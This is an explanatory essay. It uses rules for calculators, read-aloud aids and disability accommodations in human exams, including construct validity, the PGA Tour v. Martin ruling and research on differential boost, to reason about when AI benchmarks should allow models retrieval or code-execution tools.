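# Calculator, open-book and accommodation rules in human exams as guides to tool access in AI evaluation

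## What a test measures and how aids can change it

Most exams have rules about what candidates may use, such as a calculator, a formula sheet, a dictionary or extra time. The rules matter because an aid can do part of the work the exam is meant to test. People who evaluate AI systems make a similar choice when they decide whether a model may search the web or run code while it answers.

In an arithmetic word problem, a pupil might have to work out how much money a theatre takes if it sells 347 tickets at $18 each and 129 at $12 each. The pupil has to read the question, see that it calls for two multiplications and an addition, and carry them out to reach $7,794. With a calculator, the pupil does the last step by pressing the right keys. A right answer worked out on paper therefore supports the claim that the pupil can set up the problem and do the arithmetic, but one reached with a calculator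 supports only the claim that the pupil can set up the problem and use a calculator.

Suppose Ana sets up such problems correctly 90% of the time but gets the arithmetic right only 60% of the time, and Ben does the reverse. If the two steps are independent, each gets 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of the questions right without a calculator. With a calculator, and assuming they never mistype, Ana scores 90% and Ben 60%. Both sets of scores are accurate, but reading one as the other would be a mistake. The scores without a calculator measure how often each pupil can solve the problems by hand, and the scores with one measure how well each can turn a story into sums.

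Test designers use the term "construct" for the skill, knowledge or ability that a score should reflect. The usual definition is the "concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure" (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025, *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*). It comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a rulebook that three American professional bodies publish jointly.

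A test score can fail to reflect the construct it is meant to measure in two ways. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of the construct. The US National Academies treat these as the major threats to a score's meaning, and Sireci (2008), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, credits the psychologist Samuel Messick with pairing them.

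Ana's scores can show either fault, depending on what the examiners want to measure. If they want to measure problem set-up, banning the calculator introduces construct-irrelevant variance, because she loses 36 percentage points for slips in arithmetic. If they want to measure the whole of school arithmetic, allowing the calculator causes construct underrepresentation, because her score of 90% doesn't reflect the four calculations in ten that she gets wrong by hand.

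An exam for bookkeepers, who work at a spreadsheet all day, also underrepresents the job if it bans every machine. But a calculator with an unfamiliar layout can add irrelevant variance, so neither banning nor allowing aids is a safe default. A test is valid only with respect to what people conclude from its scores. Lauress Wise, who co-chaired the committee behind the current *Standards*, said at a 2014 briefing by the book's leaders that particular interpretations of scores are valid for particular uses (Camara, Plake and colleagues, *Essential Guidance and Key Developments in a New Era of Testing*).

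### Target skills and access skills

Separating the skills a test requires makes it easier to decide whether an aid is harmless. Lovett's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2023), a training module for people who work in testing, divides them into target skills, which the test is meant to measure, and access skills, which a candidate needs in order to take the test at all.

Lovett's example is an exam for a class in psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits. The target skills include explaining and applying the formula X = T + E, which treats a person's score (X) as a true score (T) plus error (E). Students should also be able to describe different measures of reliability, or how consistent scores are. Finally, they should be able to calculate the standard error of measurement, which estimates how far scores typically stray from true scores,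 and use it to build a confidence interval. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error is 15 × √(1 − 0.91), or 4.5 points.

The access skills on the same exam are more basic. Students have to see and read the questions, pay attention for the whole session, fill in circles on an answer sheet inside the lines, and recall what they learned before time runs out. Lovett notes that these demands come from features of the testing situation that someone could change. For example, the teacher could drop the answer sheet and the exam would still test psychometrics.

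Lovett's rule is that a change in conditions should make up for a weak access skill and never for a weak target skill. Deciding which skills are which takes judgement. One target skill on this exam is to "calculate" the standard error. A calculator will take the square root, but the student still has to know the formula and put the right number in the right place. If the teacher wants to test that knowledge, finding a square root by hand is an access skill at most, and the calculator does no harm. A sheet with the formula printed on it is a harder case, since the teacher may also want to test whether students remember the formula.

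Whether an aid changes what a test measures depends on the test. Lovett describes a school that provides a reader for a student with a severe visual impairment in a US history exam. The score should reflect knowledge of history, not the ability to read print. Sireci warns that reading the text aloud on a reading test may change the construct. The journal editorial *Some Thoughts and Considerations on Accommodations in Testing* describes students with muscular dystrophy who tire physically during long essay papers. Extra time or spoken answers may let them show what they know about literature. Spoken answers would make little sense if the exam were meant to assess handwriting.

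### Accommodation and modification

The 2014 edition of the *Standards* calls a change in testing conditions an accommodation if it removes a barrier and leaves the construct unchanged, and a modification if it alters the construct, so that scores no longer mean the same thing. In the passage that Rodriguez and Thurlow quote, accommodated scores should be close enough in meaning to ordinary ones "that they can be aggregated together". Tindal (2025), in *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, describes a modification as leaving the construct incompletely or partially measured, which is close to underrepresentation.

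Changing the rules for some candidates can make scores more comparable. Identical conditions require the same access skills of everyone, and some candidates lack those skills for reasons unrelated to the subject. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes the purpose of accommodations as making scores depend less on factors irrelevant to the construct. Lovett points out that a badly chosen accommodation instead adds irrelevant variance.

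Whether a calculator is an appropriate aid depends on the construct being tested. Oregon State University tells its staff that a simple calculator could be a reasonable accommodation for a student whose learning disability affects arithmetic. The instructor or department typically decides whether arithmetic is essential to the course, within legal limits and in consultation with the university's disability office. The same calculator could therefore be an accommodation for that student in a biology course but a modification in a basic numeracy course.

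The two words divide the cases clearly in theory, but Lovett cautions that people often do not know whether scores remain comparable, so his module uses "accommodation" for both kinds of change. He treats it as an empirical question in each case whether scores are comparable, how far and in what respects. The editorial on accommodations finds little research to guide such decisions, at least outside educational testing. It attributes this to professionals' long habit of treating each accommodation as a one-off judgement about an individual, and to disabilities varying so much in kind and severity that coherent studies are hard to run. Procedures such as the five questions that the measurement specialist S. E. Phillips proposed in 1994 can help people make the judgement more carefully, but they do not replace the missing data.

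Gathering data on the effects of accommodations can take years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tracked what American students know since 1969, had to admit students who needed accommodations while keeping its results comparable over time. According to Tindal, NAEP began studying the effects of accommodations in 1996. In 2000 and 2001 it reported results for several subjects using split samples, one with accommodated students and one without, and it did not complete the change until 2002.

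The 2014 definitions are still current, though a revision is under way. In June 2024, the book's three sponsors, the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), named a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). At AERA's 2026 meeting, AERA and NCME held a session on major proposed changes to the chapters on applications, such as educational and workplace testing, and asked members for comments. NCME's *Testing Standards* page still listed the 2014 edition as the latest in September 2026.

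### The same choice for AI systems

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text and, later, at producing answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The weights normally stay fixed after training. They contain whatever the model has retained of chemistry, French or case law, so they are its closest equivalent to what a candidate has memorized before an exam.

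By itself, a model takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces more of the same. To open a web page or run a program, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which it acts. In outline, the harness sends the model a question and a list of tools, and the model produces either an answer or a request in a fixed format, such as a search query. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

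Retrieval and code execution are among the most common tools. With retrieval, the harness finds passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model, much as an open-book exam gives students a textbook. With code execution, the model writes a short program, and the harness runs it (usually sealed off from other systems) and returns the output. Given the theatre question, a model with code execution can write one line of code and copy down 7,794, while a model without it has to work out the digits itself. Current models will get this calculation right either way, but on harder problems, access to the tool can determine whether the model answers correctly.

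Evaluators can set tool access in many ways, and three conditions are useful reference points. In the closed-book condition, the model answers using only its trained weights and the question. In the retrieval condition, the evaluator gives the model reference text or lets it search a defined collection. In the full-tool condition, the model may use search, code execution and other software within stated limits.

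Suppose a test question is about the maximum dose on a drug's official label. A correct closed-book answer suggests that the model retained the figure from training or inferred it from something it retained. If the evaluator supplies the label, a correct answer shows that the model can find a figure in a document and report it. If the model has the open web, it also has to find the label, tell the current version from an old one and decide when to stop searching. A researcher who wants to know what the weights contain would learn little from a score earned with full tool access, and the closed-book score would be of little use to a hospital that plans to give its staff a model with a drug database.

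Many other setups fall between these conditions. An evaluator might allow code but no search, or supply three relevant passages, either alone or among ten thousand irrelevant ones. "Search" can mean a saved copy of the web or the live one. Even closed-book tests differ, because some let a model write out pages of working before it answers and others require an immediate answer. Letting a model write out its working is probably the closest equivalent in AI testing to giving a person scratch paper and extra time.

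Models also need access skills. Many automatic graders look for the answer in a set form, such as a single letter on the last line, and a model that reaches the right answer but formats it differently gets no credit. A model that chooses the right search but formats the request incorrectly gets no results. If the evaluator wants to measure medical knowledge, both failures are construct-irrelevant, like a pencil mark outside the circle on a human exam.

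The parallel with exams is imperfect, though. An accommodation is for a particular candidate who faces a particular barrier, whereas an evaluator usually sets one tool policy for every model in a comparison, which is more like a calculator rule for a whole exam. It is also easier to separate a candidate from a calculator than a model from its harness. Companies often sell the model and harness as one product, so a claim about "the AI system" may refer to the weights alone or to the weights plus everything the harness can reach. Philosophers have their own accounts of what it takes for a model to have a capability, but an evaluator has to choose a set-up before testing starts, so in practice they need to work out which conditions fit which claim about an AI system.

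## Deciding which skills the score should reflect

Someone has to decide what the score is for before anyone can tell whether an aid is harmless. Research helps with much of what follows, but people who agree on every fact about an aid can still want the score to mean different things. Rodriguez and Thurlow define an accessible test as one that lets people show their knowledge of the target construct. They concede that the target construct is itself a "hidden component of significant ambiguity" in this definition. They also treat the choice of what to measure as partly a matter of values, so they ask who takes part in it.

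American schools have long had a similar argument about whether an adult or a computer may read the passages in reading tests aloud to pupils who struggle with print.

### Reading the passages aloud

Reading a passage takes at least two skills. Decoding is turning letters into sounds and words, and comprehension is working out what the words mean together. An adult who reads the passage aloud does the decoding and leaves the comprehension to the pupil. Reading aloud is therefore an accommodation if decoding is an access skill on the test, and a modification if it is a target skill.

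NAEP, the US national assessment, treated decoding words as a target skill in its reading test. Papers prepared for the National Assessment Governing Board's *Reporting and Dissemination Committee* (2013) explain that staff may read out only the instructions on that test, "because decoding words is part of what the NAEP framework is measuring". The board's framework defines what each test covers. The same papers allow staff to read out the questions in mathematics, science and history. A pupil with dyslexia could therefore listen to a word problem about theatre tickets but had to read a short story alone. The two rules are consistent because the maths test was not designed to measure decoding.

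The ban on reading aloud led schools to leave some pupils out of the test. NAEP encouraged pupils to take the test without forbidden aids, but schools could still exclude those whose education plans called for one. The aid was nearly always reading aloud on the reading test or a calculator throughout the maths test. Inclusion had improved by 2013, when Maryland was the only state to test fewer than 95% of its sampled pupils in reading. Ten years earlier, 19 states would have missed that goal in fourth-grade reading. Excluding pupils also raises the average score. When statisticians estimated scores for all the excluded pupils with disabilities or limited English, most state averages were about 3 to 6 points lower than the published ones. So a rule that protects the meaning of each pupil's score can make the average less accurate.

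In 2013 two groups of states were using federal money to write shared tests for the Common Core, a set of curriculum standards, and they set different rules on reading the tests aloud to pupils. The Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) allowed it in every grade but added a note to the score report. According to OSSE, the District of Columbia's education agency, the note said that the pupil had received a reading accommodation and that "no claims should be inferred" about decoding and fluency. The Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium barred reading the passages aloud in grades 3 to 5, where learning to decode is central to the curriculum, Education Week reported in September 2013. In higher grades, it allowed pupils with a documented need to have the passages read aloud. Schools could have the questions and directions read aloud in any grade.

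PARCC had narrowed its claim about what the score measured so that it could allow the aid. Smarter Balanced kept the full claim for younger pupils, so it did not allow them the aid. Few people liked either choice, and Education Week (2013) collected the objections in an October article that the National Assessment Governing Board reprinted for its committee.

Supporters of reading tests aloud to pupils argued that a pupil who struggles to turn letters into sounds may still be able to draw inferences from a text or pick out its main idea. A report by the National Center on Educational Outcomes at the University of Minnesota called it an "artificial barrier" to make such pupils decode before they can answer a comprehension question. Kentucky had a broad read-aloud policy, on the premise that reading tests are meant to measure comprehension. Diane Cordry Golden, who worked in both special education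 and assistive technology, compared the opposing view to telling a child who walks with great difficulty that using a wheelchair isn't as good as walking.

On the other side, Richard Allington, an expert on early literacy, called the practice "cheating" and said that it hid poor teaching. Timothy Shanahan, another literacy expert, expected some districts to shop around for the highest scores they could get. He also argued that part of learning to read is getting the words off the page while thinking about them, and that in most studies pupils who are spared that work have a measurable advantage.

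That advantage doesn't settle the matter, because both sides would predict it. Those who see decoding as only a barrier can say the extra marks reveal understanding that print had hidden, while those who see it as part of reading can say the marks are credit for someone else's work. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, planned a special study of the effect of reading its reading test aloud. Such a study can measure how far scores rise and for whom, but the board would still have to decide whether to count decoding as reading. Shanahan's worry about score-shopping is easier to check. Both consortia said their field tests would reveal overuse, though Golden doubted that an end-of-year test was the right way to police how schools teach.

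Lindsay Jones of the National Center for Learning Disabilities asked why the consortia could not write some questions to test decoding and others to test comprehension. Her organization wanted to restrict reading aloud only on questions about decoding and fluency. Suppose a pupil can read 40% of the words on a list and correctly answers 80% of the questions about a passage after hearing it. A teacher would learn much more from those two figures than from a single mark of 45% on an unaided test, because a pupil who decodes well but understands little could get the same mark.

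Given Shanahan's point about doing both at once, the proposal has a gap, because a pupil might decode a list of words and follow a spoken story but lose track of the meaning when doing the two together. Examiners who care about the combination still need an unaided passage, along with the separate measures if there is enough testing time.

Education Week reported in July 2013 that CAST, a research organization that promotes accessible test design, was uneasy about PARCC's note, even though it preferred the new manual to earlier, stricter drafts. Perry Zirkel, a professor of education and law, thought Smarter Balanced's approach might be legally safer than drawing attention to an accommodation, since an earlier lawsuit had led the Educational Testing Service to stop marking scores earned with extra time. Mitchell Chester, who chaired PARCC's governing board and voted for the policy, didn't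 think there was a right or wrong answer and said, "I think it's more a philosophical question."

### Where the rules stand now

Smarter Balanced gave up its ban within two years. Drinkwater (2015), an assistant superintendent at Oregon's education department, told schools that the consortium had voted on 6 March 2015 to let a person read the passages aloud in grades 3 to 5. The change took effect immediately, but pupils in those grades still couldn't use text-to-speech software for the passages. The consortium expected only about 1–2% of pupils with disabilities to qualify, such as a blind child who wasn't yet proficient in braille. Smarter Balanced's *Usability, Accessibility, and Accommodations Guidelines* (2026) now allow both software and human readers in all grades, and the scores count as valid. A formal plan must still document the pupil's need, and the 1–2% estimate hasn't changed.

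PARCC seems to have dropped its note by the 2017–18 school year. In November 2014 it had a form on which parents acknowledged that the report would carry the note. The sixth edition of its manual, for 2017–18, has a similar form without that sentence (PARCC, 2017), though the omission doesn't prove that PARCC had dropped the note. On the later form, PARCC promised "a valid score" to pupils who met all the guidelines. If a school read the passages to a pupil who did not meet them, the score might not count at all. New Meridian, which took over PARCC's test content, still listed text-to-speech for passages as an accommodation in its *Accommodations and Accessibility Features* (2019).

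States tend to make the same distinction between passages and questions. According to the National Center on Educational Outcomes' *Accommodations Toolkit*, Hawaii let human readers read out the directions and questions on its English test more freely than the passages, which they could read only as an accommodation. The center also found that states most commonly allowed text-to-speech for reading passages as an accommodation for pupils with disabilities. In Kansas, districts apply for approval before software may read the passages to a pupil (Kansas State Department of Education, 2024). NAEP introduced a new reading framework in 2026, so its 2013 table may no longer reflect its current rule.

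These policies mostly decide the question by looking at the pupil, which leaves it unclear what skills the score reflects. The South Dakota Department of Education (2016) quoted Smarter Balanced's claim for reading in a memo, that students can "read closely and analytically to comprehend" increasingly complex texts. The department wrote that in grades 3 to 5 this claim combines the ability to read with the ability to understand what was read. If a school read the passages to a pupil who did not meet the criteria, "no conclusions can be reached" about those skills. But a pupil who meets the criteria gets a valid score after hearing the same passages, despite doing just as little decoding.

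Eligibility rules can determine who has a fair claim to help, but a score earned by listening still doesn't measure decoding. PARCC was more exact on this point in its note, which it used to tell parents and schools what the score left out, whatever the pupil's diagnosis. An AI model has no diagnosis or formal plan, so an evaluator can justify giving it a tool only by appealing to what the score is supposed to mean.

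### The legal version of the question

Examiners face much the same question under US disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers exams for admission to schools and colleges and for professional licences, among others. Its list of reasonable accommodations, quoted in the Rodriguez and Thurlow chapter, includes changes to examinations and "the provision of qualified readers". Under the Justice Department's more detailed regulation, when a disability impairs a candidate's sensory, manual or speaking skills, the results should reflect the candidate's aptitude, achievement or "whatever other factor the examination purports to measure", and not the impairment.

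The regulation makes an exception where the impaired skill is what the exam "purports" to measure. An exam for accountants should not penalize poor eyesight, for example, but an exam for court interpreters can mark how clearly a candidate speaks. This wording lets the testing body decide first what the exam measures. The testing body must still offer suitable aids unless it can show that an aid would fundamentally alter the measurement of the skills or knowledge being tested, or would impose an undue burden.

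The best-known ruling on fundamental alteration is *PGA Tour v. Martin*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision about golf. Casey Martin, a professional golfer, had a circulatory disorder in his right leg. Walking a course caused him pain and risked a fracture that could lead to amputation, so he asked to ride in a cart. The PGA Tour, which runs the leading American tournaments, required players to walk and argued that the fatigue of walking was part of the contest. The case depended on the Act's general duty to make reasonable modifications, which has its own exception for changes that would fundamentally alter what an organization offers. The Court ruled for Martin by seven votes to two.

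Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, described two ways a change could fundamentally alter a competition. Doubling the width of the hole, for example, would alter something so essential that the change would be unacceptable even if it applied to every player. A smaller change could also fundamentally alter the competition if it gave the disabled player an advantage over the others as well as access to the game.

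The majority found that the cart neither changed an essential part of golf nor gave Martin an advantage. It held that the essence of golf is making shots and that the general rules of the game do not require walking. The Tour allowed carts in the early stages of its qualifying competition and on its tour for older players. On advantage, the Court relied on the trial judge's findings that walking a course, about five miles in five hours, burns about 500 calories and does not cause significant fatigue. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk more than a mile, and he got more tired than his able-bodied competitors did walking the whole course.

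Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a dissent, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined, that every rule of a game is arbitrary, so a court cannot separate the essential rules from the rest. In his view, walking is part of the game if the people who run the tournament say it is.

Scalia's argument has some force for a game, but less for an exam. People use exam results to decide who can safely practise medicine or which pupils need help with reading, so an exam's rules can be judged by how well they serve those decisions. The majority asked whether the walking rule served the Tour's stated purpose and whether the Tour applied it consistently, and this method suits exams well. An examiner who calls a skill essential but waives it at the resit would have a weak case. Evidence about calories showed that walking added little fatigue, but no measurement could have shown whether fatigue should count in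 golf.

### Listing the steps in a benchmark question

The Act protects people and doesn't entitle an AI model to a search engine. But the people who build benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score and compare models, also have to say what their scores purport to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined the ability or other phenomenon they were testing, and nearly a hundred did not. They judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

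In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite, meaning an ability made up of smaller ones. The designers defined the ability this way but did not necessarily test each part separately. Bean and colleagues recommend doing so, much as Jones did for reading. They also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in particular formats, which can itself be difficult for models.

An evaluator can apply the exam bodies' reasoning to a benchmark in three stages. First, the evaluator writes down the claim that the score should support, specifically enough that someone could dispute it. Next, the evaluator lists everything a model must do to earn full marks, including dull steps such as formatting the answer. Finally, the evaluator marks each step as a target skill or an access skill for that claim. The model must perform the target steps itself, but the evaluator can supply, simplify or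 remove the access steps.

A legal research test might include this question: "A private company runs a written licensing exam for surveyors. It refuses to let a blind candidate use screen-reading software. What would it have to show for federal law to allow the refusal?" Under the regulation described above, the company would have to show that the software would fundamentally alter the measurement of the skills or knowledge the exam is meant to test, or would be an undue burden. The table marks the steps for three claims someone might want to make about a model.

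| Step | The model knows US disability law | The model can apply a rule it is given | The system can do a junior lawyer's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the wording of the question | Access | Access | Access |
| Recognize which area of law governs | Target | Access | Target |
| Produce the rule | Target, from memory | Access, because the evaluator supplies the text | Target, by searching |
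| Check that the rule is still in force | Access, if the question gives a date | Access | Target |
| Apply the rule to the surveyors' exam | Access | Target | Target |
| Cite the source accurately | Access | Access | Target |
| Put searches and answers in the form the software accepts | Access | Access | Access |

Searching is equivalent to reading aloud here. It replaces a target skill under the first claim, is a needless obstacle under the second, and is part of the job under the third.

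The list can also show that a question is badly chosen. Under the first claim, applying the rule is an access step, but it isn't easy, so a model could remember the regulation perfectly and still get the surveyors' case wrong. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model remembers should ask for the rule outright. For the reverse problem, where a test needs background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores, so that models don't lose marks for lacking it. For strict formats, they suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

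When an evaluator supplies an access step, the aid should do that step and as little else as possible. Smarter Balanced's instructions for human readers are a good example. Readers must read each question aloud exactly as written, in a neutral tone and without gestures, and they may not define, paraphrase or interpret anything. The consortium's pop-up glossary is similarly limited. It explains selected words in maths questions but is unavailable for reading passages. For the second claim in the table, this principle would mean giving the model the regulation's text without commentary on how it applies to licensing exams.

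The evaluator can check the result against Stevens's two kinds of alteration. The first would be giving every model a tool that returns a finished legal memo on the surveyors' question. The comparison between models would stay fair, but the tool would have done the research, just as a wider hole would make golf easier for everyone. The second would be giving one model a better search engine than the others. Each model would still have to do its own research, but part of the gap in their scores would come from the search engines.

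Marking steps one at a time has the same weakness as testing decoding and comprehension separately. In real legal research, what a lawyer reads in one case changes the next search. A model might do well when given the right documents, and write sensible searches when asked to, but fail to change course when it is halfway through researching the wrong statute. Anyone making the third claim therefore needs scores on the whole task, with separate tests of the steps to help explain failures.

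People will also disagree about how to fill in the table. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though they were experts using a shared codebook. A benchmark's designers could ask two lawyers to fill in the table separately before writing any more questions. If one lawyer marks "check that the rule is still in force" as a target skill and the other marks it as access, the claim is still too vague, and the designers need to say whether the score should cover keeping up with changes in the law.

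## Testing whether an aid changes what is measured

If a step is an access skill, an aid that supplies it should help people who struggle with that step, make little difference to others, and still require candidates to use the target skill themselves. Researchers can check the first two predictions by comparing scores with and without the aid. The third is harder to check, and much of the research on accommodations does not test it.

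### Phillips's five questions

Phillips's 1994 list sets these checks in a wider procedure for deciding whether to depart from standard conditions. In Lovett's updated version, the questions are roughly these:

1. Will the change alter how the scores behave statistically?
2. Will it interfere with measuring the target skills?
3. Would it also raise the scores of people without disabilities?
4. Could the candidate adapt to the standard conditions?
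5. Is the process for deciding reliable and valid?

Lovett applies these questions to a candidate who wants extra time on a certification exam for a health profession. For the first question, the exam body looks for research comparing standard and extended sittings of this exam or similar ones, to see whether the scores are equally consistent and predict outside measures equally well, and whether particular exam questions become unusually easy or hard for one group. For the second, it asks subject experts and the people who use the scores whether speed is part of the skill. Speed might matter much more for a paramedic working out doses in an ambulance than for a dietitian planning a week's meals.

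Answering the third question requires research on how much extra time helps candidates with and without disabilities. To answer the fourth, the exam body checks the candidate's records for signs that they need extra time rather than just prefer it. Lovett prefers treatment or teaching to accommodation when a weakness can change.

The fifth question is about the people who decide which students get an aid, and they have a poor record. Helwig and Tindal (2003) asked teachers which pupils would benefit from having a maths test read aloud, then tested about 1,200 pupils with and without the aid. The teachers couldn't predict who would gain. Wealth also seems to affect who gets accommodations. Lovett reproduces New York Times figures from 2019 in which 5.8% of students in the richest 1% of schools had a formal disability plan, against 1.5% in the poorest 1%.

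### The interaction hypothesis and differential boost

Most research has focused on the third question. The interaction hypothesis holds that a proper accommodation raises the scores of people who face the barrier and has little or no effect on anyone else's. The critic Zuriff called this the "maximum potential thesis" because it assumes that people without the barrier are already doing as well as they can.

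A weaker version allows everyone to gain, as long as those who face the barrier gain more. This is differential boost, and it takes four average scores to calculate:

boost = (aided score − unaided score, for the group with the barrier) − (aided score − unaided score, for the group without it)

The strong version requires the second bracket, the gain for other pupils, to be close to zero, while the weak version requires only a positive boost. Suppose reading a maths test aloud raises the scores of pupils with dyslexia by 12 marks and those of other pupils by 5. The boost is 7 marks, which fits the weak version, but the 5-mark gain for other pupils is inconsistent with the strong one.

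The main early review is *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati. The National Research Council commissioned it in the early 2000s, and it led to a journal article in 2005. The reviewers found more than 150 papers on accommodations, but only 38 analysed data on their effects, and only 21 of those assigned people to conditions at random. Most of the studies showed gains for every group, with larger gains for pupils with disabilities or limited English. The reviewers concluded that the strong hypothesis was "on shaky ground" and proposed the weaker one instead.

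### Extra time

The reviewers had firmer evidence on extra time than on most aids, but it is easy to misread. Runyan (1991) gave a reading test to 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without, and recorded their scores after the standard 20 minutes and again when they finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly, and with extra time they caught up with the other students' 20-minute scores. Zuriff pointed out that anyone who finished within 20 minutes had no way to improve. The design therefore limited the faster readers' gains, so the result supports the strong hypothesis less than it appears to.

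Zuriff (2000) reviewed this study and four unpublished dissertations. Students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, but students without disabilities also gained in half of them. All six comparisons on the ACT, a college admissions test, supported the strong hypothesis, but none of the four on the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, did.

Chiu and Pearson (1999) pooled results across studies, measuring gains in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. Extra time raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for other students, or about 5.6 and 4.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Most of the benefit was therefore general, with students with disabilities gaining only 0.07 standard deviations more than the others.

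Larger figures often lack a proper comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) found an average effect of 0.48 for timing accommodations among students with learning disabilities. Without the matching figure for other students, we can't tell whether the accommodations helped students with learning disabilities more.

The SAT, the other big American admissions test, shows how much the comparison matters. Camara, Copeland and Rothschild (1998) studied students who took it twice. Those with learning disabilities who had standard time first and extra time second gained 38.1 points in maths and 44.6 in the verbal section. Students without disabilities, who had standard time on both occasions, gained only 11.8 and 12.9 points, which reflect practice and another year of school. If the first group would have gained as much without extra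 time, the extra time added about 26 points in maths and 32 in verbal. The same reasoning gives about 18 and 22 points for students who had extra time first and standard time second.

In a separate study, Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley estimated that time-and-a-half would raise the scores of students without disabilities by about 20 points in maths and 10 in verbal. Combining the studies gives a boost of roughly 12 to 22 points in verbal and −2 to 6 in maths, so the apparent threefold advantage in maths nearly disappears. These figures are only a guide, because the groups chose their own conditions and may differ in other ways.

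Extra time doesn't seem to give people knowledge they lack. Students with low maths ability did not benefit from it in the maths studies reviewed in *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores* (Cawthon, Ho and colleagues, 2009). On the SAT, students in the middle of the range gained most, whether or not they had a disability. We would expect this if extra time lets people use skills they already have.

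When everyone gains from extra time, the time limit itself may be the barrier. Suppose most pupils run out of time around question 34 of a 40-question maths exam. If the exam is supposed to measure reasoning, the standard score understates their ability. Extra time corrects this, and is just as legitimate for a pupil without a diagnosis. Sireci and colleagues suggest longer limits for everyone, since most of the tests they reviewed weren't meant to measure speed. Massachusetts had already removed time limits from its state tests.

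On the paramedic's exam, the same gains would only show that extra time had made the exam easier. Lovett therefore advises examiners who find a general benefit to return to the second question or to build the change into the test for everyone. If speed is irrelevant, they shouldn't give extra time to a few and leave the rest with scores that are too low.

### Reading aloud

Results for reading aloud are less consistent, partly because studies mix maths tests with reading tests, where decoding may be a target skill.

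Weston (2002) gave 119 fourth-graders two matched maths tests, one in the ordinary way and one read aloud. Pupils with and without learning disabilities both did better when the test was read aloud, but those with disabilities gained about twice as much. Tindal and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 164 fourth-graders to hear a maths test or read it, and only the pupils with disabilities did better when they heard it. Meloy, Deville and Frisbie (2000) studied the effect of reading four tests aloud, including reading comprehension, with 260 pupils in grades 6 to 8. Both groups gained a lot, and the difference between their gains was too small to rule out chance. Kosciolek and Ysseldyke (2000) played a recording of a reading test to 31 younger pupils.

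| Study | Test read aloud | Gain, pupils with disabilities | Gain, other pupils | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weston | Maths | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Tindal and colleagues | Maths | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| Meloy and colleagues | Four subjects, including reading | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Kosciolek and Ysseldyke | Reading | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

All the gains are in standard deviations. The last row shows how uncertain a conclusion from a small study can be. The gain for pupils with disabilities narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sireci and colleagues say in their discussion that the study supports the interaction hypothesis, but they list it in their summary table as showing no gain.

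Buzick and Stone (2014) later combined 19 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation*. They found that reading the test aloud raised the reading scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.56 of a standard deviation. Students without disabilities also gained, but less. Gains were smaller in maths than in reading, where the aid is most likely to replace the skill being tested.

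Education Week's *NAEP Provides Vehicle for Study of Read-Aloud Option* (2014) reports the results of the special study of NAEP's reading test, which was still being planned in 2013. The study tested 1,061 fourth-graders and 1,083 eighth-graders in California under three conditions. One group read everything, another heard everything, and the third heard everything except the passages. All types of fourth-graders, including those without disabilities, scored higher when they heard the whole test, while the eighth-grade results were mixed. Fourth-graders who heard everything except the passages also scored higher, by a similar amount, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to having the passages decoded for them.

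An aid can also harm some pupils even when the average score rises. Elliott, Kratochwill and McKevitt (2001) gave 41 pupils with disabilities individually chosen packages of aids, such as extra time and help with directions. More than three-quarters had medium or large gains on maths and science tasks, but 17% did worse.

Some researchers compare an aid's effects across questions as well as people. Weston found that reading aloud helped more with word problems than with plain calculations. Cawthon and colleagues cite similar work by Bolt and Thurlow, in which the benefit was greater on questions that were hard to read. This pattern is useful evidence because an aid that simply made the whole test easier would not be expected to help more with wordy questions.

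### Why a positive boost is not enough

The National Research Council uses a spelling test to show that results can fit the interaction hypothesis even when an aid changes what is measured. A teacher reads out words for a class to write down, and a week later gives an equally hard test with dictionaries available on request. The second test no longer measures spelling. But if the dictionaries help pupils who are still learning English and not native speakers, the results fit even the strong form of the hypothesis. The native speakers might not benefit because they are too proud to ask for a dictionary or because they already had nearly full marks.

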